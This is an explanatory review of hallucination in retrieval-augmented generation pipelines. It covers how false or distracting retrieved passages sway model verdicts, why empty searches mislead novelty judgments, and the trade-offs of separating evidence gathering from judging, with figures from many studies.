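# Hallucination in retrieval-augmented pipelines that search and compare in one step, and what separating the steps changes

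## What it means to search and compare in one step

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search program finds text relevant to a question, and the system adds it to a language model's input before the model answers. Lewis and colleagues introduced the technique in 2020, and it now underlies chatbots that search the web and tools that answer from a company's own files. Many of these systems also use the documents to judge something, such as whether a claim is true, whether a research idea is new, or which of two figures is larger. Often the search and the judgment happen in one call to the model or in one running conversation. The model then bases its verdict partly on the retrieved text, and that verdict may confidently contradict the one the same model gives without the documents. Some designers therefore separate gathering evidence from judging it, but whether that helps depends a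 good deal on exactly what they separate.

### From question to answer

*Question Decomposition for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Ammann, Golde and Akbik, 2025) uses the example question "Which planet has more moons, Mars or Venus?" Before any question arrives, the system's builders split a collection of documents into passages, and an encoder (a small neural network) turns each passage into a list of numbers, so that texts on similar subjects get similar lists. An encoder then does the same to the question, or query. The retriever scores each passage by multiplying its list with the query's list entry by entry and adding up the products. It keeps the passages with the highest scores, ten of them in the paper's experiments. Some systems add a reranker, a second model that reads the query and one passage together and scores the pair again. This is slower than comparing lists but more accurate.

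The language model finally receives one long text x: the question followed by the surviving passages. It writes its answer y one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the probability of the whole answer is a product:

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) · p(y₂ | y₁, x) · p(y₃ | y₁, y₂, x) · …

Each token the model generates depends on all of x and on every token before it. The formula doesn't mark the passages as evidence or the question as the thing to decide. A false sentence in the third passage enters the calculation in the same way as the user's instruction, so any difference in how the model treats them must come from its training or the wording of the prompt. All the text in front of the model at a given moment is usually called its context.

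The model's other source is its parametric knowledge, which is what it learned in training and can state without a passage. This knowledge stops growing when training ends. In *Retrieved but Not Read*, Walters, Chen and Toni (2026) collected 225 facts that had changed after the models' training cutoffs, such as footballers' clubs and companies' officers. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna correctly answered 24 of 103 open questions about these facts closed-book (with no passages).

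The two sources can be measured separately. In *Faithfulness-Aware Uncertainty Quantification for Fact-Checking the Output of Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues (2025) take a sentence that a model has already written, delete the passages from the input, and run the model over the same words to see how probable they are now. If the sentence was likely with the passages and becomes unlikely without them, the model probably wrote it because of the passages.

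### False answers and unsupported answers

Researchers working on summarisation and similar tasks used to call an output hallucinated when it contradicted the source text or couldn't be verified from it. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models*, proposed a division that suits open-ended systems better. Factuality errors conflict with real-world facts or have no basis in them. Faithfulness errors depart from the user's instructions, the supplied context, or the answer's own logic. For RAG the supplied context matters most, and Fadeeva and colleagues define the two properties narrowly. They call a claim factual if established, verifiable knowledge supports it and faithful if the retrieved passages entail it, so a claim can have either property without the other.

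Walters and colleagues give a real case of an answer that is faithful and false. In a prompt dated 8 August 2026 they asked a deployed model whether it was accurate that Alex Chriss is the CEO of PayPal. The model ran one search, got 18 results, opened none of them, and replied that the claim was accurate, citing an article on PayPal's own site. The article was out of date. Enrique Lores had taken over on 1 March. The answer agreed with its source, and a check that compared only the two would have passed it. (Whether the article produced the answer is another matter, since the model's training data also predated the change.)

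The opposite case looks less harmful. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (Alansari and Luqman, 2025) gives the example of a model that correctly says Jane Austen wrote *Pride and Prejudice* and adds that she completed the manuscript in 1797. The date may well be correct, but it isn't in the reference text.

Researchers disagree about which of these errors should be called hallucinations. Fadeeva and colleagues reserve the term for factual errors and object to methods that flag true statements just because the search found no support for them. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) instead treats hallucination and factuality as separate concepts, because judging factuality requires an outside authority, while judging support requires only the evidence the model was supposed to use. Under that definition, the PayPal answer is wrong but not a hallucination.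 Using the word for both kinds of error is more convenient, as long as the writer says which kind a given study counted.

Which error matters more depends on the request. Someone who asks what a policy document says wants a faithful answer even if the document is wrong, but someone who asks a plain factual question wants a correct one. For this reason, Jin, Yang and Chen (2026) argue in *When Context Misleads* that no fixed level of trust in passages can be right, and that always following them harms factual accuracy when the search returns something misleading. Context compliance, in which a passage overrides the answer the model would have given without it, is therefore sometimes what the user asked for.

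On balance, retrieval helps a lot. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tested a range of models on difficult multi-turn questions in law, research, medicine and coding, and checked whether the cited sources existed and supported what the models had written. Web search cut the hallucination rate of Claude Opus 4.5 from 60.0% to 30.2%, and that of GPT-5.2-thinking from 53.8% to 38.2%. With search, however, Opus 4.5 hallucinated slightly more on coding, and GPT-5.2-thinking slightly more on law. On the research questions, search reduced GPT-5.2-thinking's wrong references from 28.1% of claims to 6.4%, but in 51.6% of claims the model still cited a real paper for content the paper did not support.

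Newer models show the same pattern. Walters and colleagues found that search raised accuracy on checking claims by 27 to 42 percentage points across seven configurations, to between 77.2% and 93.8%. *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026) found that web search consistently improved models' ability to detect and correct hallucinations. Strong models gained a little and weak models gained more, but weak models with search sometimes still did worse than the best models without it.

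### Tasks that involve comparison

A single passage may state the value that answers a lookup question, but often no passage states how two or more things compare. In fact-checking, the most studied case, a system compares a claim with evidence and returns a verdict such as supported, refuted, not enough information or conflicting evidence. Novelty checking compares an idea with earlier work. Contradiction detection compares one text with another, as in *HalluPeer* (2026), where models look for sentences in peer reviews that misrepresent the paper under review. Other comparisons determine which of several things is larger, earlier or more profitable.

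These tasks are harder to search for because the facts they need tend to be in different documents. Ammann and colleagues give the example of asking whether NVIDIA, Apple or Google made the biggest profit in 2023. A single search on the whole question is likely to return a market overview that mentions all three companies but gives none of their profits. Their pipeline has a model write sub-questions, searches for each one separately, and reranks the pooled results against the original question. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that each require several supporting facts, this raised the answer score (F1, a measure of word overlap with the reference answer) from 31.3 to 35.0. Sub-questions without the reranker raised it only to 32.3, so fetching more passages helped little without reranking.

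Passages can also be too narrow. *HalluPeer* compares a judge that reads the whole paper with one that reads only the chunks selected by a keyword search. When the judge was prompted for an explicit contrast, the correlation between its verdicts and the correct labels fell from 0.26 with the full paper to 0.15 with the chunks (1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance). A sentence in a review may contradict a point that appears in two places in the paper, or one that appears once and is qualified later, and a chunk that resembles the sentence may not contain the relevant passages.

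A model can judge an idea "new" only by failing to find a match, because no document states that nobody has had the idea before. That verdict is therefore only as reliable as the search behind it, and the same is true of "not enough information". If the model reads ten passages and finds no match, it has ruled out a match only in those ten passages.

The results of Walters and colleagues suggest that skill at lookup does not reliably carry over to comparison. With search, the open-weight model gpt-oss-20b answered 95.4% of their plain questions correctly. When given a sheet of statements about a person or a drug and asked to find the one that had gone out of date, it missed that statement in 22.4% of cases. GLM-5.3-Flash, which did about equally well on the plain questions, missed it in 1.9%. The two tasks covered different mixes of subjects, so comparing does not account for all of the gap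 between gpt-oss-20b's two results. But the gap between the two models is hard to explain except by a difference in how well they compare.

### Two meanings of "one step"

"One step" can mean two things. The first is that the model runs the search itself. *SoK* (Mishra, Niroula and colleagues, 2026), a survey of this area, describes standard RAG as "retrieve once, then generate" and contrasts it with agentic RAG, in which the model chooses at each turn whether to search, reason, call another tool or stop. The model adds search results to a working memory and writes its final answer from that memory. Commercial assistants mostly work this way now. For example, *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?* (2026) tests five commercial models that can each choose whether to use their vendor's web search.

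The phrase can also mean that a model reads the evidence and gives its verdict in the same context. This is the sense that matters for hallucination in comparison tasks. Ordinary RAG has a separate retriever, often with no language model that could judge anything, but it is still a one-step pipeline in this sense because the same call reads the passages and gives the verdict. If an agent runs its own searches and then passes its findings to a judge that starts with a clean context, the pipeline is staged, even though a model did all the searching.

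Confusing the two senses leads people to misread the evidence. Walters and colleagues tested 50 out-of-date claims about athletes' clubs. When gemma-4-31b had to find the right page in a menu of search results, it endorsed 14 of the 50. When the researchers put the page directly into the prompt, it endorsed none. For gpt-oss-20b the count fell from 11 of 47 to 1 of 50, and for the smaller qwen3-8b only from 16 to 8 of 49. The experiment mostly shows the value of having the right page in front of the model, since gemma-4-31b had opened no page in any of its 14 failures. It does not prove that separating search from judgement works, because even in the better condition the model read the page and gave its verdict in the same prompt.

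Another test by the same researchers bears more directly on the shared context. An agent's running context starts with the question, and everything the agent retrieves is added after it. When the researchers repeated the full prompt after each opened page, with the pages and settings unchanged, 41 of the 157 fact-sheet checks that had failed now passed.

Even a careful comparison of search with no search can accidentally change the structure of the pipeline. In *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?*, three of the five models needed two calls with search but only one without it, so for those models the two conditions differ in structure as well as web access.

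### Five degrees of separation

Between a single prompt and a fully divided system lie several designs, which differ in what reaches the step that gives the verdict.

- Degree 0: one prompt, verdict at once. The question and the passages go in together and the answer comes straight out. The basic RAG system described above works like this.
- Degree 1: ordered steps within one output. The prompt tells the model to list what the passages state, then compare, then decide. This is a form of chain-of-thought prompting, which draws out intermediate reasoning before the answer. The order changes, but the passages, the notes and the verdict still share a context.
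- Degree 2: separate calls that pass on raw passages. Ammann and colleagues' system belongs here. One call writes the sub-questions, the search runs, and a fresh call answers from the original question and the selected passages. The answering call never sees the sub-questions, but it does read every passage in full, including any misleading parts.
- Degree 3: separate calls that pass on only extracted facts. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) comes close. An investigating agent must submit each finding as a short claim with a pointer to its source, a checker goes back to that source to confirm it, and a verdict may cite only findings that survived. Because the investigator also proposes the verdict, the rule limits what counts as support more than what the proposer has read.
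- Degree 4: separate software or models with a frozen evidence packet. The judge receives a fixed set of passages or quotations and cannot search for more. In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) a program also checks the judge's reply afterwards, and replaces a "supported" or "refuted" verdict with "not enough information" unless the judge itself rated at least one passage as pointing that way with a confidence of 0.6 or more.

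In both ordinary RAG and degree 4, a model reads passages and rules on them in a single call. Ordinary RAG passes the retriever's top-ranked passages straight to that call, whereas at degree 4 a separate stage has already chosen the evidence and closed the packet. Because the packet is fixed, other software can check the verdict against it, and researchers can give the identical packet to several judges.

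A higher degree is not always better. Extraction at degree 3 can discard a qualification that the comparison depends on, much as the chunks did in *HalluPeer*. Moving up the scale also tends to change the number of calls, the amount of text and sometimes the model at the same time, so a study that finds an improvement from degree 0 to degree 4 has not shown which of those changes produced it.

A frozen packet does not shut out parametric knowledge either. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) reports a test on 300 claims in which the packets held only items written for other claims, so a judge relying on the packet should nearly always have answered "not enough information". A 9-billion-parameter judge still reached a decided verdict on 43 of them, and a 27-billion-parameter judge on 21. In 33 of its 43 cases, the smaller judge gave the same verdict as it did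 with the proper evidence. Some of those verdicts may come from reading a connection into unrelated passages, but so much agreement suggests that the judge was partly answering from memory.

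## Why a retrieved passage can change a verdict

P(a | q) is the probability that a language model gives answer a when it sees only the question q, and P(a | q, c) is the probability when it also sees retrieved context c. *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?* (Chen, Qian and colleagues, 2026) uses the question of whether cracking your knuckles causes arthritis. The correct answer is "no". Suppose that P(no | q) is 0.9. If the search returns a page repeating the popular myth, P(yes | q, c) may also be 0.9, even though the model's training is the same in both calls and only the input differs.

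In this notation, context compliance means the model gives the answer favoured by P(a | q, c) even though P(a | q) favoured a different one. This is the right behaviour when the passage is accurate. For example, a model trained before Enrique Lores took over at PayPal should answer with his name if the retrieved page gives it. The same behaviour replaces a correct answer with a false one when the passage is wrong.

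The final answer alone does not show which source decided it. As Chen and colleagues point out, a model that answers "no" after reading the myth may have detected the conflict, ignored the page, or repeated a memorized answer. Their own procedure, Context-Driven Decomposition, elicits the model's prior answer while the passage is still in the context, so the passage may have affected that answer.

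Two theoretical accounts describe how the sources compete. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) treats the outcome as a margin between two scores, one for the answer the passages support and one for the remembered answer. Both scores depend on which passages are present and in what order, so a small change in the prompt can flip the result. Xu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *A Theory for Token-Level Harmonization in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, treat generation with passages as a blend of two probability distributions and derive a net effect:

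benefit − detriment = KL(p_R(r) ‖ p(r | z)) − KL(p_R(r) ‖ p(r | z*))

Here p_R is the distribution of text in the retrieved passages r, z is a concept drawn from the model's own knowledge, z* is the concept the model infers from the passages, and KL measures how far one distribution is from another. The first term is large when the passages contain much that the model would not have predicted. The second is large when the model's predictions still differ from the passages even after it has inferred what they are about.

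Neither the benefit term nor the detriment term measures whether a passage is true. Xu and colleagues count unfamiliar text as a benefit because they reason from the case where the passages are accurate. A fluent falsehood about a subject the model barely knows could therefore score as a large benefit with little detriment, roughly when a reader would most want a warning.

### The model accepts a false passage

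The simplest way to get a wrong verdict is for the search to return a false statement and the model to repeat it. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) put one false sentence before each of 450 factual questions, mostly about films and books. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the false answer 99.1% of the time, GPT-5.5 98.4% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 97.6%.

The models did not know many of the answers. Without the sentence, GPT-5.5 answered 62.0% of these questions correctly and Claude 52.0%. But ignorance does not explain the result, because in a variant where the prompt reminded the model of its earlier answer, GPT-5.5 adopted the false answer on 98.2% of the questions it had answered correctly and 98.3% of those it had got wrong. *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval* (2026) rules out ignorance by keeping only questions that a model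 answers correctly closed-book, so that it can attribute later errors to the passages.

Jeripity Venkata found two ways to weaken the effect. The first was to include the model's own closed-book answer as an earlier turn in the conversation, before the false sentence. Claude then followed the sentence 85.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 84.0%, falling to about 71% for both on the most widely read-about subjects. Gemini's rate barely changed. The second was to change the instruction. On 100 questions, all five models tested followed the false sentence every time when told to rely only on the document. When told to use their own knowledge, with the sentence still visible, Claude followed it 7.6% of the time, GPT-5.5 6.1% and Gemini 11.8%, though DeepSeek V3 still followed it 70.8% of the time.

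So for the first three models, compliance looks more like a default than an inability to resist. Unfortunately the instruction that protects them also gives up the reason for searching. A designer who knew which passages were false could simply delete them. (A lone false sentence is also an easier trap than a real results page, where other passages may contradict it.)

### A distractor steers the reasoning

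A passage can make a model's answers worse without containing anything false. A distractor, for example, is on the right topic but does not help answer the question. *Lost in the Noise* (Lee, Jo and colleagues, 2026) added distractors to eleven sets of test questions. On MuSiQue, whose questions each require several facts, Gemini-2.5-Pro's score fell from 87.3 to 37.4 when the distractor resembled the question, but only to 85.0 with a random document.

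As the resemblance increased, the models wrote more text while reasoning and were right less often. Longer distractors did not lead to longer reasoning, so the models seem to have been reasoning about material they mistook for evidence. Removing only some of the distractors may not help much. *The First Drop of Ink* (2026) found that the first tenth of the hard distractors usually caused more than a tenth of the total loss in accuracy.

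A mistaken inference can cause further errors because, once the model writes it down, it becomes part of the context for everything the model writes next. Lee and colleagues suggest this is why agents with tools beat the plain reasoning models on clean inputs but did worse on noisy ones, because hypotheses drawn from a distractor re-entered later planning steps. Searching again can make the error worse. Huang (2026) notes in *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* that if a model misidentifies the entity linking two facts, its remaining searches can lead to a coherent answer about the wrong subject. The later passages may all be accurate and agree with one another.

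It is less clear how firmly an early mistake fixes the outcome. Liao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning*, took correct solutions to competition maths problems, changed the answer by 1 or 10, and gave the altered text to the model as its own first reasoning step. A 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model's accuracy was 28.5% with the altered step and 94.8% with the unaltered one. For Qwen3-8B, the figures were 37.0% and 71.4%. The unaltered step was close to a complete worked solution, though, so the baseline was generous. On the paper's own benchmark of flawed first steps, the largest drop in accuracy among eight models was 11.4%.

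Other experiments that planted errors found conflicting effects of the error's position. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), 33.5% of early errors carried through to the answer, against 27.4% of middle ones and 22.5% of late ones, and task difficulty mattered more than position. *Not All Errors Are Created Equal* (2025) found the reverse order in Qwen2.5-7B on school maths, where a wrong number in the last of four steps cut accuracy by 51.69%, compared with 14.64% for one in the second step. These results support the claim that a mistake can carry through from any point, and more often on hard tasks, but not the stronger claim that the first steps decide everything. The evidence comes from errors planted by hand, though, not from errors that models picked up from passages.

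Models may also be uncertain about verdicts reached this way. Lee and colleagues found that the models' uncertainty over their next words rose steadily as the number of distractors increased from zero to ten. A system that outputs only "supported" or "refuted" doesn't show the user this uncertainty.

### An empty search passes for proof of absence

Suppose that an earlier case exists with probability 0.9, and that the search finds it, if it exists, with probability 0.6. The search can come back empty in two ways. Either the case exists and the search misses it, with probability 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36, or there is no such case, with probability 0.1. An empty result therefore has probability 0.46, and after one, the probability that the case exists is

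0.36 / 0.46 ≈ 0.78.

The empty search lowers the probability that the case exists from 0.90 to 0.78, so the case is still much more likely to exist than not. A model that compares an idea only with the search results has nothing to match it against, so it labels the idea new, and in this example it is wrong 78% of the time.

A better search helps less than one might expect. From the same starting point, the search would have to find existing cases more than 89% of the time before "new" became the better bet, and about 99.4% of the time before "new" was 95% certain. Repeating the original search would leave a probability of 0.59 after two empty results and 0.37 after three, provided that each search missed cases independently. Rewording one query is likely to miss the same documents again, so real repeats would be worth less. (The calculation also assumes that the model recognises the case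 whenever the search finds it.)

*When Absence Is Evidence* (Min, Edemacu and colleagues, 2026) gives the general rule that finding nothing justifies "no" only if the evidence is complete for some scope and that scope contains everything the question asks about. For example, a conference may have published a paper with a certain phrase in its title even if none of the top 20 search results has that phrase. The full index of titles would show whether it did.

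Three models were tested on pairs of cases that had the same question and listed facts and differed only in what the evidence covered. Under plain prompting, Qwen3.5-9B wrongly answered "no" in 37.2% of the cases where the evidence did not cover the question, Claude Haiku 4.5 in 40.8% and Gemma-4-12B in 76.0%. Stating the rule and asking for step-by-step reasoning reduced these rates to 27.9%, 12.4% and 24.8%. The models did worst when only the type of source implied that a list was partial. Under the four main prompts, they handled those lists correctly at most 27.9% of the time. Telling the models to be more cautious mostly replaced one error with another, as they answered "unknown" more often when the evidence was complete.

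None of the three was a frontier model, so the rates may not carry over to stronger models. But Min and colleagues gave the models the evidence rather than having them search for it, so the mistake arose in the judgment itself. The judge in a staged pipeline, which receives a fixed packet of evidence, can therefore make the same mistake, and will probably keep making it unless the packet records what was searched and how much the search could have missed.

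### Memory and passages mix without labels

Suppose a user asks which of two companies made more profit in 2023. A retrieved page gives the first company's profit for that year, but no page gives the second's. The model uses a 2021 figure from its training data instead, compares the two and says which company made more. Each figure may be accurate for its year, but the comparison is invalid, and the reader can't tell from the answer that one figure wasn't retrieved.

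*FaithfulRAG* (2025) describes this as an inconsistent blend of retrieved context and parametric knowledge. Forbidding the model to use its memory could prevent this, but understanding a passage requires some background knowledge. The paper argues that existing methods of enforcing such a ban suppress what the model knows and make it more likely to misread the passage.

Labelling each statement with its source is a milder remedy. Huang reviews an experiment on Astute RAG, a system that keeps retrieved passages distinct from accounts the model wrote from memory. Adding the labels raised accuracy by 2.1 points on one set of questions, lowered it by 0.7 on another, and raised it by 0.6 overall. The effect is small, perhaps because knowing a statement's source does not show whether it is right. Labels can still prevent some double counting. Several retrieved pages may copy one article, and several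 accounts from memory may repeat one error, so agreement within either group is weak confirmation.

### The case for separating the steps

One way to reduce these errors is to show the judge less text. An extraction stage can remove distractors before the judge reasons about the verdict. It can also require a source for every figure, which would show that the 2021 profit came from memory rather than a passage. Extraction offers much less protection against a false passage, because it can reproduce a false statement accurately. Something else has to check the source or supply an independent answer.

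It may seem odd that a judge could do better with less information. An ideal judge couldn't. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, show this with a standard result called the data processing inequality. Let Y be the correct answer, C the full context, and M a message that one stage writes from C and hands to the next. Then

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M),

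where I, the mutual information, measures how much one thing reveals about another. The proof idea is simple: anyone holding C could write M from it and then apply the same decision rule as the later stage. The best possible error rate with C is therefore never higher than the best possible with M.

Real models use C imperfectly. Tran and Kiela represent this by replacing C with a degraded version, C̃, for a model that loses track of relevant text or is misled by distractors. C̃ does not necessarily contain more usable information than M, so a well-made extract can work better. *PACE* (2026) gives two conditions for applying the argument against stages in practice: both systems use the same number of reasoning tokens, and the single model does not get worse as its context grows. The inequality also assumes that M comes from C alone. A later stage that runs its own search adds information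 that was not in C.

Tran and Kiela compared systems with equal reasoning budgets on questions that require several facts. A single model was best or statistically tied for best at every budget except the smallest. They divided the reasoning among stages but did not give a judge a fixed set of retrieved evidence, so the result is stronger evidence against splitting up reasoning than against filtering passages.

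Separating the steps also lets people inspect each stage's output. *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (2025) looks for the earliest stage that went wrong, because errors propagate and a developer wants to fix the first one. But the diagnosis can be disputed. Human annotators attributed errors to the retrieval stage more often than the paper's automatic classifier, which tended to attribute them to the stage that wrote the answer.

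### What a later stage cannot recover

The main drawback of separating the steps is that an early mistake may be final, because a judge who sees only an extract cannot restore a qualification that the extraction dropped.

Errors also accumulate. Suppose that the search finds the necessary evidence for 90% of questions, extraction copies it correctly 90% of the time, and the judge compares correctly 95% of the time. The whole pipeline then succeeds in

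0.9 × 0.9 × 0.95 ≈ 0.77

of cases. A one-step system has to score above 77% to beat it. If it uses the same search and cannot answer when that search fails, it must read and compare correctly in more than 85.5% of the remaining cases. It has to do the same work, after all, and separation pays only if dividing that work makes the parts reliable enough to cover the losses between them.

Multiplying the three numbers assumes that any single failure spoils the verdict and that the stages fail independently, so a question on which extraction fails is no more likely than any other to be misjudged. If every stage fails on the same hard questions, the pipeline could succeed as often as 90% of the time, but if the failures never coincide, it succeeds 75% of the time. Correlation between errors can therefore raise the success rate much more than it can lower it, and testing each stage separately does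 not show which case applies.

Whether one failure spoils the verdict depends on what information the later stages receive. *Re-derivability Decides What a Staged Agent Pipeline Recovers After an Upstream Fault* (Bu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) split the solving of 120 arithmetic word problems into four stages (extract, set up, compute and format), with each stage receiving only the previous one's output. Even without planted errors, the pipeline scored lower than a single call on three of four small models. On Qwen3-14B it scored 56.7%, against 83.3% for the single call. A simpler three-stage version roughly tied with the single call, so the drop depends on how the designer divides the work.

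The researchers then planted a wrong value in the first stage's output, and Qwen3-14B's accuracy fell to about 21%. Showing the original problem to the next stage raised accuracy to about 53%, and showing it to all three later stages raised accuracy to 60%. When they replaced every word of the problem with a blank, accuracy no longer recovered, so the benefit came from the problem's content, not the longer prompt.

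In a retrieval pipeline, the original problem corresponds to the question plus the source passages. Passing the question to every stage takes little compute and carries little risk. Including the passages too lets the judge recover a dropped qualification, but brings back the distractors the extraction stage was meant to remove.

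## Experiments that keep the question fixed and change the passages

Researchers can measure how much distractors and false passages harm a model's answers by asking the same question several times and changing only the passages. If everything else stays the same, the passages must have caused any difference in the answers. In practice, other things often change too, and some of the more dramatic effects are smaller after accounting for those changes.

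### Four inputs for the same problem

In *Retrieval-Infused Reasoning Sandbox*, Ying, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a test called DeR² from theoretical research papers published between 2023 and 2025. Doctoral students each took a paper in their own field and wrote a question about its main result, an answer, and a list of the concepts (such as theorems and formulas) needed to reach that answer. They also collected documents from the paper's references. Some of these contained the concepts, others were distractors on the same topic, and none contained the answer. Each question comes with 6.5 documents on average.

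Fourteen models answered the questions under four conditions, twice each, with no web access. The table gives the share of correct answers.

| Input besides the question | Average of 14 models | Gemini-3-Pro | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 55.9% | 64.2% | 65.8% |
| List of the needed concepts | 75.4% | 80.9% | 83.8% |
| Relevant documents | 62.9% | 68.3% | 71.4% |
| Relevant documents and distractors | 51.2% | 53.7% | 71.1% |

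Every model did better with the relevant documents than with none. Once the distractors were added, twelve of the fourteen did worse than with no documents, though one of them by only 0.3 points. Gemini-3-Pro scored 10.5 points lower with the full set than from memory, even though the set contained everything it needed.

GPT-5.2, by contrast, gained 5.3 points from the full set and lost almost nothing to the distractors. Gemini-3-Flash also gained, from 60.5% to 66.0%. So distractors don't always do harm, and resistance to them doesn't depend only on general ability, since Gemini-3-Pro ranked second without documents and Gemini-3-Flash third.

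On average, models lost 12.5 points when they had to find the concepts in the relevant documents instead of reading them from a list, and another 11.7 points when the input also included distractors.

### Do the documents disrupt the reasoning?

Ying and colleagues think a model often has a workable line of reasoning from its own knowledge, drops it when it is given documents, and then fails to build a sound one from them. This would explain how a model can do worse with more information, but something besides the documents also changed.

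With no documents, the model received the question in a single prompt. With documents, it worked as an agent that listed the files and opened them one per turn, and its prompt included instructions to cite them and not to guess. The paper describes the input format as identical across conditions, but the prompts in its appendix differ. On questions where a guess is often right, an instruction not to guess could by itself lower the score.

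The researchers also cut any text over 30,000 characters down to its first and last 15,000. Many theory papers are longer than that, and their key definitions and theorems are often in the middle, which would be removed. If the cut applied to each document separately, it hurt both document conditions and can't explain the effect of distractors. If it applied to all the documents joined together, adding distractors would have pushed relevant text out of the input. The note inserted at the cut refers to an "observation", a common term for the result of a tool call. This suggests the documents were cut separately, but the paper doesn't make this clear.

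The screening of the problems raises a different doubt. Annotators were supposed to keep a problem only if a model failed it three times without the concepts. Yet the tested models solved over half the problems with nothing but the question, and even the weakest solved 49.3%. Newer models may have known more than the ones used for screening. Some answers may have been easy to guess, or the model that graded them may have been lenient. The disruption account depends on some closed-book success, because otherwise there would be no sound reasoning to disrupt. But if many of those successes were lucky or wrongly graded, there was less sound reasoning to disrupt than the scores suggest.

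For five of the models, the researchers also estimated what share of the needed concepts appeared in the written reasoning. It was 27.9% with no documents, 28.0% with relevant documents and 27.8% with the full set, compared with 68.6% with the list. Accuracy for the same five models fell from 61.7% with relevant documents to 48.8% with the full set, while the share of needed concepts barely changed. Either the measure is too crude to detect what went wrong, or the models were reaching many of their answers without relying on those concepts. These results don't support the idea that distractors make a model overlook concepts it would otherwise have found.

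The most trustworthy comparison in DeR² is between the relevant documents alone and the same documents with distractors, because both conditions used the same prompt and procedure. Adding distractors lowered scores by 11.7 points on average, and by 14.6 for Gemini-3-Pro, which is good evidence that distractors hurt most of these models. There is weaker evidence that giving a model documents can be worse than giving it none.

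### Replacing true passages with false ones

*Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval* varies the share of false passages instead. It uses 100 questions from TruthfulQA, a collection built around common misconceptions, such as those about cracking knuckles. Without retrieved passages, GPT-4o answered 74 correctly and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B answered 49. The main measure is the share of these correct answers that become wrong when the passages are added, so it excludes questions the model already got wrong without them.

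Each question came with three passages, of which none, one, two or all three were false. The true ones came from Wikipedia, and Llama-3.1-8B wrote the false ones in an encyclopedic style. The answering model's prompt included an instruction to choose the most reliable information if the passages conflicted.

| False passages | GPT-4o: correct answers overturned | Llama-3.1-8B: correct answers overturned |
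|---|---|---|
| 0 of 3 | 37.8% | 41.7% |
| 1 of 3 | 41.9% | 47.9% |
| 2 of 3 | 45.9% | 58.3% |
| 3 of 3 | 56.8% | 56.3% |

Accuracy over all 100 questions fell as the share of false passages rose, gradually for GPT-4o and more sharply for Llama in the mixed conditions. The differences between conditions were statistically significant (p = 0.004 for GPT-4o and 0.003 for Llama).

In the first row, GPT-4o surprisingly lost 28 of its 74 correct answers even when none of the passages was meant to be false, and 42 when all of them were. A keyword search had picked the clean passages automatically, and the study kept only the first three or four sentences of each, so some probably didn't contain the answer. Some of the original answers may also have been lucky, and the model might have lost those if asked again without passages. The falsehoods themselves therefore account for about 14 of the 74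 questions, or 19 percentage points, much less than the headline figure of 56.8%.

The models stated their wrong answers more assertively after reading false passages. The study's author scored each wrong answer from 0 (hedged) to 2 (flatly asserted). GPT-4o's average was 1.17 points higher with one false passage than with clean passages, and 1.61 higher with three. Llama's was 0.87 higher with one and 1.59 higher with three.

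Since the scale stops at 2, GPT-4o's wrong answers after clean passages can't have averaged more than about 0.4, which means that at least 60% of them were hedged. Many were probably replies to the effect that the passages didn't settle the question, which the grading would count as wrong. So the clean passages seem to have turned a good many correct answers into hedges, while the false ones produced confident errors. Asked whether a pen or a sword is more useful in a physical fight, one model chose the sword from memory and the pen after reading three false passages. (The person who scored the wording also designed the conditions, so the exact numbers deserve some caution.)

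Jin and colleagues ran a larger test in which the passages supported a wrong answer. They warned the models that the context might be misleading and told them to give the factually correct answer. NQ-Swap, one of their three sets of conflicting questions, replaces the right answer in a passage with a wrong one. CounterFact changes simple facts about people, places and things.

| Model and release | NQ-Swap, closed-book | NQ-Swap, misled | CounterFact, closed-book | CounterFact, misled |
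|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B (April 2024) | 68.5% | 49.0% | 75.8% | 30.2% |
| Mistral-7B v0.3 (May 2024) | 68.5% | 17.5% | 73.0% | 11.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B (September 2024) | 91.5% | 42.0% | 92.8% | 36.0% |
| Phi-4 14B (December 2024) | 60.0% | 35.5% | 81.4% | 46.2% |
| Qwen3-32B (April 2025) | 70.0% | 27.0% | 84.6% | 10.0% |

All five models also did worse on the third set. Averaged over the three sets, they repeated the false answer from the passage 57.9% of the time and gave the true one 25.8% of the time, so a general warning wasn't enough. But ignoring the passages would also have hurt their performance, because accurate passages helped the same models a lot. On SQuAD, where each question is about a particular paragraph, Qwen2.5-14B scored 31.2% closed-book and 94.2% with the paragraph and some distractors.

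These models were old and small when the paper appeared in August 2026, so the rates shouldn't be read as describing current systems. In Jeripity Venkata's test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 mostly resisted a false sentence when told to use their own knowledge, but that instruction is easier to follow than the one used here, which left the model to decide case by case whether to rely on the passage.

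### Passages that are relevant but incomplete

Even useful passages may not contain a full answer. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines a context as sufficient for a question if and only if some answer to the question is plausible given the information in the context. The answer doesn't have to be true, so a system can apply the test without knowing the right answer, but a page repeating a myth can also count as sufficient.

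*Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2025) illustrates the difference between relevant and sufficient passages with a question about which laboratory had the room 404 that supposedly gave the "Page Not Found" error its number. A page saying the room was at CERN is sufficient. A page explaining that the error appears when a server can't find what the user asked for is relevant but insufficient. A search engine could easily rank the second page highly.

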